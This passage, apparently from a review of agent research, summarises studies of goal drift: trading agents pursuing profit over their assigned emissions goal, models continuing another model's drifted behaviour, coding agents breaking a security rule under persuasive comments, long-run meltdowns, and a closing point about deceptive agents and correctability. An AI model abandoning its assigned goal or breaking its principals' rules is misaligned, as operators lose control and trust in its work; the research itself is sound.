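When given a simple statement of the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to reduce emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Instructing the agent to pursue only its assigned goal greatly reduced the drift.

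In a harder test, the agent first had to pursue profits and then return to its main goal of reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some over 90,000 tokens long, although in the hardest runs it was slow to sell those it already held. The other models also failed more often to sell old stocks than to stop buying new ones.

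The researchers replaced the first phase with one repeated token to test whether context length caused the drift. The agents then drifted much less. When the researchers instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that an agent tends to continue the pattern of its own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

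In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and usually went further. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the takeover tests in the investment firm.

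These takeovers are disturbances in Flint's sense, but they affect the context rather than the outside world. A coding agent can recover from a broken file because its instructions are intact and the test results show the damage. If its context contains a long record of an agent pursuing a different goal, the same weights may continue that pattern. Menon and colleagues also changed the assigned goal halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched to the new one.

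An agent may also depart from its assigned goal because training has given it other preferences. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. One rule was to put speed first and skip a repeated security check. The code comments contained arguments against this rule. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule instead required the check and the comments contained arguments for speed, it broke the rule far less often.

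Haiku 4.5 rarely broke rules without pressure, but it also drifted towards security and privacy in some of the tests. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when given comments in favour of more detailed data. So the direction of the drift depended on the model as well as the prompt. This looks more like weighing a goal against another one than forgetting it. The evidence covers only three pairs of values in small, somewhat artificial projects.

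Much longer runs can fail in a less orderly way. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a test in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. The better models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovers. The meltdowns don't clearly coincide with the context window filling up. By Flint's standard, the agents have a target and a basin of attraction around it, but they occasionally leave the basin for reasons nobody has identified.

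Agents that never drifted from their goals could be dangerous too. Menon and colleagues point out that deceptive agents are currently less dangerous because they struggle to hold a goal over a long context, and that agents without this weakness might also be harder to correct.
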